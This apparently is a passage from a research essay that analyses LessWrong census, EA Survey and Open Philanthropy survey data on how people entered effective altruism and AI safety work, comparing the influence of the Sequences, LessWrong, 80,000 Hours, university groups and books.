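The link between how much people had read and whether they belonged to the alignment community is untested. Screwtape reported the two as separate totals, and no cross-tabulation appears to have been published. In 2024, 111 people had read all or nearly all of the Sequences and 62 were members of the alignment community. All 62 could have been among the 111, or none of them. If the two were unrelated, about 25 people would be in both groups.

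Someone could do the count from the public answers. Screwtape has already split respondents by whether they had finished the Sequences, but he was looking for differences in reasoning skill. With so few people, the membership rate among people who had finished the Sequences would have to differ from the rate among everyone else by about ten percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

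Even a gap of that size wouldn't show that the essays led people to alignment. Screwtape warned that people who read several thousand pages of the Sequences are hardly a random sample of the population, and the census has no dates to show whether the reading or the interest in alignment came first.

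## How did LessWrong's share of newcomers to effective altruism change?

Unlike the LessWrong census, the EA Survey reaches effective altruists who have never used LessWrong, so it can show how LessWrong compares with other ways people first hear of effective altruism. In 2014, more respondents had first heard of it through LessWrong than through any other source. By 2024, fewer than one in ten had, and the two largest sources were personal contacts and 80,000 Hours.

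Respondents choose one answer for where they first heard of effective altruism, and as many as they like for what was important in getting them involved. According to *A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, a post that previewed the 2014 results, the question on first contact was about the term "Effective Altruism", but several people took it to mean the ideas. Many effective altruists had accepted the ideas before they heard the name. Someone who picked up the ideas on LessWrong could have answered "friend" because a friend later told them the name, and someone already convinced by the philosopher Peter Singer could have answered "LessWrong" because they first saw the name there.

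The answer "LessWrong" also covers more than the Sequences. Moss, in *EA Survey 2019*, sorted the comments of 58 people who had chosen it. About a quarter mentioned HPMOR, 14% mentioned an in-person event, and 14% mentioned a local group. The figures below therefore cover both the site and the community around it.

### Where people first heard of effective altruism

| Survey | People | LessWrong | 80,000 Hours | Personal contact |
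|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 31.4% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 20% | 3–5% | 11% |
| 2017 | no figure | second-largest source | fifth-largest source | largest source |
| 2018 | 2,593 | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| 2019 | 2,137 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 14% |
| 2020 | 1,912 | about 8% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| 2022 | over 3,500 | no figure | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| 2024 | at least 1,700 | 6–7% | 15.8% | 17.9% |

The numbers for 2018 to 2020 include only people who answered the question. Those for 2014 and 2015 include everyone who identified as an effective altruist, even some who skipped it, and the number for 2022 is everyone who took the survey. For 2024, both the number of answers and LessWrong's share are estimates. A book, article or blog post made up 12.7% of the answers that year, and 220 people described the one that had introduced them to effective altruism, so there must have been at least 1,700 answers.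 LessWrong was the first source for 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women, and roughly seven in ten respondents were men, so its overall share was probably between 6% and 7%.

The 2014 figure also appears as 39.1% in the survey team's later comparison across years. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues counted 255 people who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, which is 31.4% of 813. The higher figure probably leaves out the 68 people who did not answer and the 92 who chose "Other", since 255 is 39.1% of the remaining 653. Leaving out these groups matters much less for later years. Without "Other", for example, the 2019 figure would rise only from 9.6% to 10.5%.

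On either basis, most of the fall happened before 2018. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by .impact (later renamed Rethink Charity), puts LessWrong's share at 20%, but 20% of the sample did not answer the question. Among those who did, its share was about 25%. It was still the largest source, well ahead of personal connections. By 2018 its share had halved, and it has fallen more slowly since.

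LessWrong's share could fall this much in so few years because effective altruism was growing very fast. One reader of the 2015 results pointed out that 37% of respondents had first got involved that year and another 24% the year before. Because most of the sample was new, a change in how newcomers arrived could quickly change the overall share. Part of the early drop may also be because the 2014 organisers shared their survey on LessWrong but not on the sites of several other large sources of newcomers.

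### Did fewer people come through LessWrong?

The share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 (255 of 813) to 20% in 2015 (about 470 of 2,352). The number of these respondents almost doubled, however, because the sample was nearly three times as large.

The same calculation gives about 310 people in 2018 and 205 in 2019. These numbers include everyone in the survey who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, whatever the year, so they don't measure new arrivals. Apart from deaths, the count can fall only if some of these people stop identifying as effective altruists or stop taking the survey. The number of respondents varied from just over 2,000 in 2020 to over 3,500 in 2022.

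A better way to count arrivals is to sort one survey's respondents by the year they first heard of effective altruism, as Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* does. The number of respondents rose from a little over 200 for the period 2009–2012 to 700 for 2017, and most sources brought in more people over time. But LessWrong and Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, had brought in fewer people since 2015, in absolute numbers as well as in share.

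This is reasonably good evidence of a real decline. People drop out of effective altruism over time, so earlier cohorts look smaller than they were when they joined. That would tend to hide a decline from 2015 to 2017, but one still appeared. However, people who join through different sources might leave at different rates, and the newest members may be less likely to hear about the survey.

### Survey years and cohorts

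The table compares surveys that each mix people who joined recently with people who joined long ago. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 effective altruists had come through LessWrong, and another 1,000 people then joined, none of them through LessWrong. The next survey would show LessWrong at 15%, although its share of newcomers had been zero. LessWrong's share in the surveys therefore lags behind changes in recruitment. It can also change because the organisers changed the answer options or reached different people.

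Comparing cohorts, or groups of respondents who joined in the same year, avoids most of this, because everyone answers the same questions in the same survey and the newest cohort contains only newcomers. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford ranked the sources for each cohort in the 2017 survey. LessWrong was among the top three for every cohort from 2009 to 2015, but was not in the top five for 2016. Activity on LessWrong was at its lowest around that time.

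LessWrong's share of newcomers did not return to its earlier level after the site relaunched in late 2017. In 2019 Moss again found a clear decline from older to newer cohorts. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, and the 2024 survey show the same pattern.

Comparing cohorts could exaggerate LessWrong's early importance. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* warns that people who heard about effective altruism from different sources may have dropped out at different rates. If people from LessWrong tended to stay longer than others, they would make up a larger share of the older cohorts today than they did at the time.

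The 2014 survey questioned early members before most had had much time to leave, and LessWrong was already the largest source. That figure may be too high because of where the organisers found respondents. But 80,000 Hours had separately asked its members how they had learned about effective altruism, and Hurford and colleagues report that LessWrong came second, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. Attrition alone is unlikely to explain LessWrong's high rank in both early surveys.

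The cohort comparison is the stronger evidence on how newcomers arrive, but it shows the direction of a change much better than its exact size. In the 2018 survey, 25% of people who had joined that year had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. A year later, Moss looked again at people who had joined in 2018, and the figure was 17%. People's first contact cannot have changed in between. But the 2018 survey took place partway through the year and caught relatively few of that year's newcomers, and the two surveys probably reached somewhat different people. Moss had also added new answers, such as podcasts, which a few people could have chosen instead of 80,000 Hours.

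### Why did LessWrong's influence fall less?

In 2014, 316 respondents said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved, more than for any other item on the list. That is 39% of all 813 respondents, though the later comparison across years gives the share as 44.1%. The share had dropped to around 20% by 2017 and has stayed there. Over the decade, the share of people crediting LessWrong with some influence roughly halved, while the share who had first heard of effective altruism there fell by about four fifths.

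The main reason is probably that people can find LessWrong after their first contact with effective altruism. Someone who hears about effective altruism from a friend and starts reading LessWrong a year later can still name LessWrong as an influence, though not as their first contact. The wording used up to 2019 encouraged such answers because it covered anything important in "altering your actions" in the direction of effective altruism, as well as what had got people into it.

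The numbers fit this explanation. In 2014, only 61 more people named LessWrong as an influence than had first heard of effective altruism there. In 2024, about 20% named it as an influence, while 6–7% had first heard of effective altruism there. Even if everyone in that 6–7% also named LessWrong as an influence, about two thirds of the people who named it must have first heard of effective altruism elsewhere.

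LessWrong has still declined relative to other influences. The nine items in the 2014 list received 1,700 selections in total, and LessWrong accounted for 19% of these. By 2024 the list was longer, and people who chose anything chose 3.7 items on average. If about 20% of them chose LessWrong, it accounted for about 5% of selections. At least five other influences were more common that year: 80,000 Hours, personal contact, GiveWell (which recommends charities), effective altruism groups and Scott Alexander's blog.

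Comparing cohorts is less reliable for influence than for first contact, because newer members have had less time to read LessWrong. Moss described a dramatic decline from older to newer cohorts in the share crediting LessWrong as an influence, but Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that the newest respondents named fewer influences of any kind. Some of them would presumably read LessWrong later.

After 2017, LessWrong's overall share stayed at around 20% for seven years. If people who joined through other sources never went on to read LessWrong and find it important, that share should have kept falling as new members replaced older ones. This suggests that a good number of them did, although a change in who took the survey could have had the same effect.

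### What took LessWrong's place?

80,000 Hours grew the most. It was the first source for 3–5% of respondents in 2014 and 2015, and for 15.8% in 2024. In the newest cohort of the 2024 survey, its share was 24.6%. It also became the most common influence, rising from about 20% of respondents in 2014 to 59.2% in 2024. It was still the most common when the analysts left out respondents who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours.

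Some of this growth came from people who were already looking for advice. Of the 92 people who described how they had found 80,000 Hours in 2019, 23% said they had been searching independently for something like careers that do the most good. Another 17% had heard about it from someone they knew. In 2022 independent searches were again the most common explanation, and far fewer people mentioned advertisements. But Sleegers and Moss noted that some of the searchers might have reached the site through an advertisement in the search results. A reader of their results put 80,000 Hours' marketing budget for 2022 at $2.6 million.

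The share of respondents who first encountered effective altruism through a personal contact rose from about 15% in 2014 to 22.6% in 2022, then fell to 17.9% in 2024. The share who named personal contact as an important influence grew more clearly, from about 30% in the early surveys to 45% in 2024. Among highly engaged respondents it was 60.9%, more than twice the share among the less engaged. The highly engaged group included people who worked at effective altruist organisations or spent a lot of time on the community, so it probably resembles the people who make careers in the field more closely than the full sample does. Their involvement may also have led them to meet more effective altruists.

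Local and university groups rose from 3% of first contacts in 2015 to about 8% in 2024. The share of people naming them as an influence rose from about 10% in 2014 to 30.6%. Part of the increase may be relabelling, because Giving What We Can's local chapters became effective altruism groups in about 2017. Giving What We Can was one of the largest sources of newcomers in the earliest cohorts, but in the 2018 survey it accounted for at most 5% of the people who joined in each year after 2012.

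Podcasts had a shorter rise. They were the first source for 15.2% of people who joined in 2020, almost as many as 80,000 Hours, and most of those who gave details named the American writer and podcast host Sam Harris. Podcasts' share was lower among people who joined after 2022.

Many readers of Alexander's blog belong to the same wider rationality community as LessWrong's readers. Between 2018 and 2024, LessWrong's share of first contacts fell from 12% to 6–7%, while the blog's share rose from 5%, when it was called Slate Star Codex, to 8.4%, under its new name, Astral Codex Ten. Their combined share fell from about 17% to about 15%.

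LessWrong's decline since 2018 is therefore a poor measure of how many people still come from the rationality community. Some had moved from one of its sites to another, as they had in the LessWrong census. The combined share of LessWrong and the blog has changed much less since 2018 than LessWrong's share alone, though it was not steady throughout and was about 13% in 2020. The blog's 8.4% in 2024 also includes many people who reached the survey through the blog.

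Because respondents chose a single answer, the results also hide some overlap between sources. In 2019, seven of the 35 people who gave details about discovering effective altruism through Slate Star Codex mentioned LessWrong, and some said it could have been either. About 13 of the 75 people who chose "I don't remember" but still wrote something also mentioned LessWrong. Counting these people under LessWrong would raise its 2019 share by about one percentage point, which would not change the trend.

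### Did people who prioritised AI come through LessWrong?

In 2014, when respondents could choose several causes, 332 supported work on AI risk and 579 supported work on poverty. The overall figures could therefore misrepresent how people interested in AI came to effective altruism.

The survey team looked at where supporters of AI and other long-term causes had first heard of effective altruism, and gave the result in a discussion with readers rather than in its report. LessWrong was the first source for 26% of those who supported AI as a cause, compared with 12% of the whole sample. The 12% matches the figure in the 2018 survey. Among supporters of work on poverty, the pattern was roughly the reverse.

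These percentages imply that people who had come through LessWrong were about two and a half times as likely to support AI as people who had come another way. Even so, about three quarters of AI supporters had first heard of effective altruism somewhere else. LessWrong was the only source clearly overrepresented among AI supporters. 80,000 Hours recommended work on AI risk but does not seem to have brought in an unusually high proportion of AI supporters at that time.

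If the ratio of 26 to 12 had stayed the same, LessWrong would have been the first source for about 14% of AI supporters in 2024. There is no published figure to check this against, and the ratio could easily have changed. AI became a more popular cause, so its supporters may have become more like other effective altruists.

The survey team's reports on causes are less useful here. The 2018 report, in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, finds that people who were more involved gave higher priority to AI and other long-term causes. The team also built statistical models to predict people's views on each cause. The predictors included seven routes into effective altruism, such as 80,000 Hours, personal contact and Slate Star Codex, but not LessWrong. The team treated the estimates cautiously because some variables violated an assumption of the models.

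*EA Survey 2020* (Moss and Schmiess) gives average ratings for AI by level of engagement and by gender, but not by where people first heard of effective altruism. AI shared second place with research on which causes to prioritise, behind global poverty, and its average rating had risen since 2015.

The 2014 results give at most weak support to the later finding. Among respondents who had followed a link from LessWrong, 45.5% supported work on existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, compared with 40.0% of those who came from the effective altruism Facebook group and 33.9% of those whom the organisers had contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues marked the difference between all their referral groups as highly significant in a table, but wrote elsewhere that LessWrong's respondents were not significantly more likely to support this work. If support were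 equal across these three groups, random samples would show differences at least this large about one time in twelve.

Even a full breakdown would not show the order of events, because people often change causes after joining. According to the survey team, about 60% of respondents who gave priority to the long-term future had previously favoured something else. Among people who had switched causes by 2019, 57% had started with global poverty and most had moved towards the long-term future. Someone who first heard of effective altruism through GiveWell might therefore have become interested in AI years later, by reading essays on LessWrong.

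80,000 Hours may also have become a more direct route to AI safety since the 2024 survey. By March 2025 it had decided to focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. A staff member guessed this would at least slightly reduce the number of people it brought into effective altruism. David Moss, one of the survey's analysts, expected the next survey to show a fall of less than 30% in people first hearing about effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. Even with fewer newcomers, the number heading for AI safety could rise.

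## What did people already working on AI risk say had brought them in?

In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. Of these, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours. Asya Bergal, who makes grants at the foundation, reports these figures in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

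The foundation had run a similar survey in 2020 and described that survey's methods in much more detail. Both surveys covered people who already did this work or were close to doing it. The LessWrong censuses and the EA Surveys each cover a community, most of whose members work on something else.

### Who took the 2020 survey?

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the 2020 survey to learn which community-building projects had helped people get into longtermist work, so that the foundation could make better grants. They asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity whom to invite. As a rough test, advisers were to suggest someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field.

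The organisers invited 242 people, and 217 of them, or about 90%, answered. That is a very high rate for a survey that probably took three hours, though each person who finished it earned $200 for themselves or a charity. The community surveys have no comparable rate, because nobody knows how many people could have answered them. The results should therefore describe the invited group well, and the larger doubts are about how the organisers chose that group.

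The survey targeted people who knew effective altruism and its neighbouring ideas well, or who had a close enough tie to someone in the community that such a personal survey wouldn't seem strange. A machine-learning engineer who took up safety work at her company without meeting an effective altruist would probably not have been invited. The survey therefore shows what mattered to people with some connection to effective altruism or the rationality community, but it can't show what share of people entered AI safety through those communities.

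The organisers also preferred people who had come to the advisers' attention since mid-2017, which biased the results against the Sequences. Someone who read the essays in 2009 and was a well-known AI safety researcher by 2015 would usually not have qualified. The median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in about 2015. Rose thinks most of the influences people reported took effect between 2015 and 2018, when LessWrong was mostly well below its peak.

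Not all respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* worked on AI. Rose (2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do in the medium term. Three categories covered AI: technical work, policy, and a mixed group that included forecasters and other staff at AI companies. Other categories covered broader policy work, global priorities research, and building the effective altruism and rationality communities. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest in two or more fields, so Rose had to decide where to put them. The results on influence combine all these groups, so they include answers from community organisers as well as AI researchers.

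### Four measures of what had helped

Respondents first answered open questions. They described how they had come to longtermist work, then listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, relative to people with similar abilities and backgrounds. From this list they chose the four factors that had mattered most. They could name anything, so books were weighed against factors such as a supportive family or a natural inclination to help people.

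Only after that did they see a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them, then named the three that had helped most. The organisers turned all these answers into four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents see a list first? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | An item's share of the 867 entries in people's lists of their most important factors | No |
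| Free-text mentions | The share of people who mentioned the item anywhere in the open questions | No |
| Impact points | An item's share of all points, with 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and the same numbers subtracted for harm | Yes |
| Top influences | An item's share of the entries in people's lists of the three most helpful items | Yes |

A work that helped ten people slightly gets as many impact points as one that helped a single person a lot. Yudkowsky's writing could therefore score well even if few people thought it had changed their careers. The measures based on top choices, by contrast, ignore influences that ranked just below the cutoff.

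People's answers depended on whether they were shown a list of options. Effective altruism groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the two measures that didn't provide a list, but fourth and seventh on the two that did. Open Philanthropy itself came 13th and 15th without a list, and first or second with one. The organisers suggested mostly ignoring that result, because Open Philanthropy funded many of the other items and could see who gave which answers.

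The organisers also checked 50 people's answers, and about one in five were inconsistent. Before seeing the list, these people had named one of its 34 items among their top factors, but they then chose a different item ahead of it. A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to say how much they like an organisation rather than how much it helped them. The organisers could not tell which answers were more accurate and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

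The organisers also calculated a second version of each measure, which gave more weight to people whose careers they and their advisers expected to do more good. Most people had a weight below 100, but a few had much larger ones and could noticeably affect the results. OpenAI, for example, scored much better with weights, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The organisers admitted that the weights were guesses. When they left out the people with the lowest weights, about 30% of the total, the main results hardly changed.

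### Which influences scored highest?

Rose found seven influences that did well on most of the measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford), and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. LessWrong, OpenAI and CFAR did as well on some measures but worse on others.

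The organisers had asked people to separate the effect of LessWrong from that of the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing. If people did so, LessWrong's less consistent score leaves out the essays that made the site known. Those essays count towards the single item for Yudkowsky's works, which presumably covers HPMOR too. Likewise, any credit for *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, counts towards the score for Bostrom's works as a whole.

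No item received more than 10% of the impact points, and an equal split among the 34 items would have given each about 3%. The best items scored about 40 times as much as the worst, whereas the organisers had thought before the survey that a few projects might be more than 100 times as important as others. So no single route into this work, including the Sequences, was dominant among people who had recently come to notice.

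Among the listed items, people gave 60–70% of the credit to organisations, 20–30% to written works, and 10–20% to groups and other discussion platforms. The list didn't include conversations with particular people. The measure of top factors does include them, and it splits roughly into 40% for organisations, 30% for specific people, 15% for written works, and 10% for groups and platforms.

These shares cover only the 38% of entries that named a specific person or one of the listed items, so about 50 of the 867 entries named written works and about 100 named conversations with specific people. Even if all 50 had named Yudkowsky's writing, that would be half the number that named conversations. The comparison somewhat understates the influence of writing, because a conversation may persuade someone only after they have read a good deal.

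The remaining 62% of entries were things like a person's altruism or medical training, or the effective altruism community in general. The organisers looked through them for a widely shared influence that wasn't on their list, but found none. The nearest was Wait But Why, a popular blog with a long post on superintelligence, but it was important to only a few people.

### Why did effective altruism groups do so well?

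Rose reports that at least 155 of the 217 respondents had some contact with a local effective altruism group. University groups received 64% of the impact points that went to groups, or 76% when weighted. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% weighted.

This may partly reflect who was invited to respond. About 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of 15 top-ranked universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. A fair number had founded or run the group they credited, and some said that running it had made them more involved. These people were probably committed before the group could have done much to persuade them.

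The essays could also have influenced people who credited a group, since a student might have read them because members of her group discussed them. The figures for groups exclude meetups for readers of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, which the organisers listed separately.

Ten of the 34 items were linked to the rationality community. These tended to get more negative reactions than the others, though some still had a large positive effect overall. Rose points out that the survey mostly collected success stories. Anyone whom the Sequences had put off entirely would not have been doing longtermist work, so the organisers would not have invited them, and the survey can't be used to estimate how many people the essays drove away.

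### How did respondents first hear of the ideas?

The organisers also asked how people had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. This question comes closer to measuring first contact with AI risk than the EA Survey's, which covers only effective altruism. Respondents answered in their own words, and one of the organisers sorted the answers.

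Personal contact was the most common source, at about 26%. Another person played a part in 36% of cases (79 of 217). No single person had introduced more than two respondents, so the introductions came from many different people.

A somewhat larger share came from LessWrong and HPMOR than in the 2020 EA Survey, where LessWrong's share was about 8%, including people who had come through HPMOR. Part of the difference may come from how the organisers sorted the answers. If a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing, and the respondent read it all and ended up on LessWrong, the organisers counted the answer as HPMOR. EA Survey respondents chose their own category, and some with that history may have chosen the friend.

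Podcasts accounted for only 2% of respondents, compared with about 7% in the EA Survey. The organisers attributed the difference to how they had chosen respondents. Respondents had typically taken two to four years to come to the advisers' attention, and many people who found effective altruism through a podcast had done so as recently as 2020.

Thirteen people (6%) described encountering two sets of ideas separately, often rationality and effective altruism, and learning only later that the two were connected. The true number is probably higher, because nobody asked about this directly.

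### What changed in the 2023 survey?

The 2023 survey reached employees of AI companies, staff at organisations working on AI, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Like the 2020 survey, it asked them to name their four most important influences without showing them a list. Bergal reports how many people named each common answer, and the table leaves out some of the less common of these.

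| Influence | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
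| SERI MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

More than twice as many people named Yudkowsky as named any other writer. Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, were each named about a third as often as he was. As in 2020, these rows cover everything an author had written, so neither book has its own figure.

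The 37 people aren't all readers of the Sequences, either. Some may have had HPMOR in mind, and others Yudkowsky's later articles on AI. The count also misses some people who were influenced by the Sequences. People could name only four influences, so anyone who ranked the Sequences fifth is left out, as is anyone who read them on LessWrong and named the site instead. Adding the people who named LessWrong gives at most 49 people, or 15%, and adding those who named Scott Alexander as well gives at most 58, or 18%. The true totals are probably lower, because some people probably named more than one of the three.

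The 329 respondents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the share naming Yudkowsky could have been anywhere from 8% to 15%. Bergal explains that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run training programmes and events. That would raise those organisations' scores. Respondents also knew that the foundation was asking, which may have reminded them of projects it funded.

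These problems matter more for a more widely cited figure, Bergal's report that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field, and treats it as evidence that recruiting and training people for AI safety works. But some respondents were only likely to enter the field, and the survey covered catastrophic risks in general. 80,000 Hours is also one of the foundation's grantees and the second most common answer in the table. The 60% is good evidence that the funded projects influenced many of the people surveyed, but a poor estimate of their influence on everyone in AI safety.

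The results are also becoming dated, because they mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. By the estimates 80,000 Hours uses, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Many of today's staff must have entered after the period the 2020 survey covered best, and some after 2022. Bergal thinks most people doing important work in AI safety before 2023 were more likely to have come through effective altruism than directly, and that more people now encounter AI safety before effective altruism, but no survey of this kind has yet tested her impression.

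### How do these results differ from the EA Survey's?

In the 2024 EA Survey, about three times as many people credited 80,000 Hours with getting them involved as credited LessWrong. The ratio was smaller in the foundation's 2023 survey, at between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many. In that survey, 66 people named 80,000 Hours, and between 37 and 49 named Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong, depending on how many of them named both Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong.

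So the rationality community's writing seems to matter more to people working on catastrophic risks than to effective altruists in general. The two questions differed, because respondents to the EA Survey could choose any number of answers from a list that had no separate item for Yudkowsky. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that LessWrong was overrepresented as a first source among effective altruists who supported work on AI.

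The foundation's surveys also distinguish LessWrong from its best-known author, Yudkowsky. In 2023, three times as many people named his writing as named the site. A fall in newcomers arriving through LessWrong could therefore exaggerate how much his influence has declined.

### Did other questionnaires ask how people entered?

Apart Research's questionnaire on first exposure to AI safety has no known published results. Its first version measured what people knew by asking how many books, articles, blog posts, films and podcasts on the subject they had consumed, and it counted a book the same as a blog post. One reader pointed out that nobody could have read 200 books on the subject, so a high total mainly identified people who read LessWrong or the EA Forum a lot.

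AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, and surveyed effective altruists separately. The company wanted to model what people in these communities believed, not to trace how they had entered the field or what they had read. Respondents volunteered, and for a time the company made donations in return for answers. Cameron Berg, who worked on the surveys, told a reader that the donations had stopped mainly for lack of budget and that the form would stay open until the analysis was finished. An open form can attract people who have time to spare or like the project, and its response rate is unknown.

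### What do individual stories add?

Two collections of career stories do give the order of events. Bergal asked nine people who had begun relevant work within about five years how they had come to it and what had mattered most. She chose them herself, partly as examples of success, so it means little that most had been involved in a university group. Their accounts are more useful for showing how someone can read a text early on without it determining their career.

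Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read HPMOR at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At university, he still expected to go into finance and thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more, and he then spent a year doing internships in the field. Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS training programme, read HPMOR and LessWrong at school. He didn't expect advanced AI any time soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020, and *The Precipice* convinced him to work on it.

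Kidd ranked HPMOR fourth of seven influences, behind his university group, *The Precipice* and a workshop, and credited it with introducing him to the Sequences. If he had listed his top four in the 2023 survey, the Sequences would have counted only as part of Yudkowsky's writing, which he would have listed because of HPMOR.

Others mentioned a book when telling their story but not when saying what had mattered most. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. When asked what had been most important, he named personal grants, MATS and people who already took AI safety seriously. Gabriel Wu, a researcher at OpenAI, received *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard, but gave most of the credit to the AI safety group there. A list of top influences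 could therefore leave out the book that first introduced someone to the subject.

*How to become an AI safety researcher*, published by Nonlinear, reports interviews with eleven people, some of whom started earlier. All eleven were at least familiar with effective altruism or rationality, and most were active in one of them. Three named *Superintelligence* as especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours.

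Several of them started by reading material from the rationality community. Alex Turner read HPMOR in 2016, but became convinced that AI safety was a big problem only when he read *Superintelligence* a year later. He then changed his research topic and doctoral supervisor. William Saunders read rationalist and effective altruist material at college, then took a master's degree and worked at Google for a year and a half before he started working on AI safety. Ramana Kumar's profile dates his reading of LessWrong to 2008, before the site opened, so he may have started with Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias.

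Some people came to AI risk by routes other than the essays. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky on the SL4 mailing list around 2003, years before the Sequences existed, and chose his university courses with existential risks in mind. Ondrej Bajgar learned about the importance of AI from Wait But Why, but began to worry about its long-term effects only after he had worked in machine learning and attended the field's large conferences.

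Vael Gates, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, came to an AI safety research centre at Berkeley through an interest in computational models of the mind. Gates first learned about effective altruism and rationality from people there.

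## Did books become a main way in?

Any of four books could have replaced the Sequences as the text that brings people to AI risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a machine much more capable than people would be very hard to control, and explains why the obvious safeguards might fail. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes building machines that learn what people want by observing them. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats AI as one of several threats to humanity's long-term future. Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. It argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

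The EA Surveys, the only source found with figures for several years, do not show that a growing share of newcomers arrived through books, or that the titles they named were about AI. Both would be expected if books like these had become a main way in.

### Which books did effective altruists name?

In the 2024 EA Survey, 12.7% of respondents first heard of effective altruism from a book, article or blog post. Of the 220 who gave details, 34.7% named Peter Singer and 18.9% named Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement. Yudkowsky came third with 3.7%, followed by the psychologist Steven Pinker with 3.2% and Scott Alexander with 2.6%. Bostrom, Russell and Ord were not in the top five, so at most about six people named each of them.

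Of the 220 people, 111 said it was a book. The table compares their answers with the 139 comments about books that Moss sorted in 2019.

| Book | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Doing Good Better* (MacAskill) | 35% | 29.7% |
| *The Life You Can Save* (Singer) | 22% | 20.7% |
| *The Most Good You Can Do* (Singer) | 19% | 9.0% |
| A book by Singer, title not given | no figure | 9.0% |
| HPMOR (Yudkowsky) | no figure | 4.5% |

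The three leading titles were the same in both years, and they are about giving and ethics, not AI. Only the fall for *The Most Good You Can Do* is too large to attribute easily to chance. HPMOR, the least common of the titles the analysts listed for 2024, was mentioned by five people (4.5%), so probably no book about AI had more than five mentions.

The analysts warned that 4.5% understates HPMOR's role, because people who had chosen LessWrong as their first source often mentioned the story too. The same problem affects the essays, because someone who found effective altruism through the Sequences would probably have chosen LessWrong but could also have chosen "book, article, or blog post", especially if she had read them as an ebook. Few people seem to have chosen the second option. About eight named Yudkowsky as the author and five named HPMOR, leaving about three who might have meant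 his essays.

These answers are about effective altruism, so they could miss people who had already learned about AI risk from a book. But even in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, MacAskill and Singer together had slightly more mentions than Bostrom and Ord. MacAskill has also written about the long-term future, so his mentions aren't only for a book about giving.

### Did more people arrive through books?

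The share of people who first heard of effective altruism through a book has barely changed. In 2019, when books had their own answer option, 6% of respondents chose it. In 2024, the survey combined books, articles and blog posts in one option, and about half of those who chose it and gave details meant a book. If the rest were similar, between 6% and 7% of all respondents first heard of effective altruism through a book.

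The wider category of books, articles and blogs has been stable too. Its share was 10.5% in 2019, or about 12% after adding 33 people who chose "Other" and then described a book, article or blog. *EA Survey 2022* puts the share at 13.1%, and the 2024 figure was 12.7%. LessWrong's share fell by about three percentage points between 2019 and 2024, without a matching rise for books.

The comparison by cohort gives even less support to the idea that books became a main way in. In the 2024 survey, only 9.15% of the newest cohort had come through a book, article or blog post, and the analysts described a decline from older to newer cohorts similar to LessWrong's. Attrition could have exaggerated that decline, but if books had been replacing the essays, their share should have been highest among the newer cohorts.

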